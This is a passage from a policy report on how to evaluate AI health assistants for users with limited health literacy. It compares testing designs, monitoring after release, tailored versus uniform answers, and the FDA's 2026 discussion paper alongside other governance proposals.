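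The other approach is to run simulated patients through whole conversations. Shawon and colleagues connect their simulator to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Building varied patients helps to map the risks, and running the conversations helps to measure them. Shawon and colleagues argue that simulation can reach populations that are slow or ethically difficult to recruit. That is a real advantage, but because these populations are hard to recruit, researchers have few real results from them to check the simulators against.

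| Design | New participants | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, several wordings | None | Worse answers to everyday wording | Missing facts, misunderstanding |
| Simulated patients | None | Questions the assistant fails to ask, warnings it omits | What real people misunderstand |
| Stratified study | About 240 to 500 | Misunderstanding and dangerous plans, by group | Rare errors, behaviour at home |
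| Monitoring after release | Consenting users | Rare errors, effects of updates | Misunderstandings that nobody notices or reports |

Companies may also object that the assistant will have changed by the time the results arrive, which is a serious problem when interviews take ten weeks. The evaluator can ask the developer to keep one version available throughout the study, but the public may be using a different one by the end.

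However, the cases, scoring rules, recruitment contacts and participants' opening messages can be reused when the assistant is updated. The opening messages are rare examples of how people with known literacy levels ask about health. The evaluator can send them to each new version and check whether the replies still contain the essential points. Later messages are less reusable because people would have responded differently to different replies. If the new replies are longer, harder to read or missing a warning, a smaller group of people can test them.

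Liu and Liu propose a similar division. Developers would check minor updates themselves, while a new model, a redesigned interface or a new link to medical records might require independent reassessment. When a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may also change it without the company's knowledge. The FDA's discussion paper asks for advice on this problem, according to Innolitics.

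### Monitoring after release

Even a large study will miss rare errors. If none of 500 participants makes a particular mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500), or 6,000 people in every million. Finding errors this rare requires monitoring real use.

Liu and Liu propose reporting unsafe guidance by group, with "disparity triggers" set in advance. For example, a developer might commit to investigating whenever the rate of unsafe guidance for users with limited health literacy is one and a half times the rate for everyone else. This requires knowing some users' literacy levels. A developer could invite a random sample of users to take a short literacy test and, a few days after a health conversation, answer a question about what they understood. Those who accept will probably be more confident than those who decline, so the results would be a minimum estimate of the problem.

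The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies bring devices to market, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of people, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. It also argues that the cost of monitoring doesn't bankrupt a company before its first sale.

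The argument for relying on monitoring after release is quite persuasive for wrong answers, because a reviewer can find them in the logs, but it is much weaker for misunderstandings. If a woman misreads "don't stop the tablets" as "stop the tablets", the conversation still looks safe in the log. She can't report an error she hasn't noticed, and if she becomes ill, she may not connect it with the assistant. Monitoring would therefore be least reliable for the harm that falls most on people with limited health literacy, so some comprehension testing should come before release.

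### Clear answers for everyone, or tailored answers

Once an evaluation has found a gap in results between literacy levels, a developer can make every answer clearer or adapt answers to each user. An assistant could adapt its answers automatically by guessing a user's health literacy from their spelling, vocabulary or earlier conversations.

Guessing users' health literacy would often go wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users have limited health literacy, and that the assistant recognises 70% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would simplify its answers for 300 people, more than half of whom (160) have adequate health literacy, and it would miss 60 people who need simpler answers. Some of the people wrongly flagged would be immigrants, people with dyslexia or people typing with one hand.

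A wrong guess about a user's health literacy does little harm if the simpler answer contains the same advice. But in the studies described earlier, models tended to leave more out when a question suggested low health literacy. Users could then get worse care because of a stereotype, with no way of knowing. Liu and Liu recommend testing matched cases to check that medically irrelevant details, such as language or income, don't change the advice. Evaluators could do the same for signs of limited health literacy by requiring the same warnings and urgency in every version.

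Giving everyone clear answers avoids having to guess a user's literacy level. It also helps good readers who are tired, frightened or in a hurry. But one version can't suit everybody. A nurse may want exact figures and an explanation of how a drug works, and a text short enough for the weakest readers may omit an exception that matters to someone else. Clearer answers may also help everyone equally and so leave the gap between literacy levels unchanged, as extra teaching did in the trial on children's medicines. They would still be worth giving, because fewer people would make dangerous mistakes.

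A reasonable compromise is to start every answer with what to do, when to do it and what to avoid, in plain words, and to put the detail below, where users can choose how much they want. Liu and Liu suggest adjustable complexity and optional comprehension checks. Choice alone won't help people who don't realise that they have misunderstood, so after high-risk advice an assistant could offer everyone a check, such as "What will you do if you faint tonight?" Offering it to everyone means nobody has to feel singled out. Some people will find the check annoying and leave, so the evaluator should count them too.

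Automatic tailoring might still work better than giving everyone plain answers or letting people choose the level. To test this, a developer could randomly assign people in both literacy groups to plain answers, answers tailored to the assistant's guess at their literacy, or answers at a level they choose. Automatic tailoring would be worth reconsidering if it clearly reduced dangerous errors among people with limited health literacy without withholding anything important from people whose literacy it misjudged.

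### What regulators and governance proposals ask for

According to FDA guidance, US rules require nonprescription drug labels to use terms that ordinary people are likely to understand, "including individuals of low comprehension". No equivalent rule seems to exist for what AI assistants tell the public.

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper comes closest to describing an evaluation that reports results by literacy level. According to Innolitics, it proposes that developers test a device on up to ten elements, depending on its use and risk. The "communication and comprehension" element includes health literacy, and "subgroup performance" includes results at different literacy levels. The tests would cover the finished product that people use, not the underlying model alone.

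The paper would also make it harder to dismiss an assistant's answers as mere information. It rates risk by how strongly the software pushes someone toward an action and how serious a wrong answer would be. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating. Software for patients might be rated riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output.

But the two literacy elements wouldn't necessarily lead to a study that reports comprehension by literacy level. A developer might have experts rate how clear the answers are and check that accuracy is similar for questions written at different literacy levels. Neither test would involve people with limited health literacy reading the answers. Some devices would reach a second stage, which could include conversations with trained actors or a study with real patients. The FDA could close this gap by asking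 for comprehension results by literacy group at that stage.

The proposed standard of comparison raises a similar problem. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that developers might compare a device with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". An assistant could give the same advice as that clinician and still leave more patients confused, because a clinician can see that a patient looks puzzled and explain again. A fair comparison would test what patients understood after each type of conversation.

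None of this is binding. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate the agency's expectations for evidence. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says formal policy could be months or years away. The paper also leaves open which kinds of software count as medical devices, so a general-purpose assistant might never face these tests. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which added generative AI to an over-the-counter glucose sensor to give personalised wellness advice and said the feature didn't need FDA review before release.

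The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating software by its independence and consequences. But it warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it wants software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework. Cost is some reason not to require a full study of every product, but it is a weaker reason to oppose a requirement that grows with the number of users and the danger of the advice, particularly if several companies share one independent panel of participants.

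Kempermann and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the OECD's system for classifying AI all recognise the need to assess AI's effects on individuals. However, they find that practical tools for assessing these effects are largely absent for general-purpose models.

Liu and Liu would base certification requirements on what an assistant can do, so one that helps people decide whether a symptom is urgent would need certification even if its maker called it a wellness product. The basic requirements would include an equity audit and communication suited to users' health literacy. Developers would also publish regular reports on harmful events and any bias they found. Liu and Liu describe their ideas for enforcement, such as through app stores and insurers, as conceptual proposals that institutions have yet to validate.
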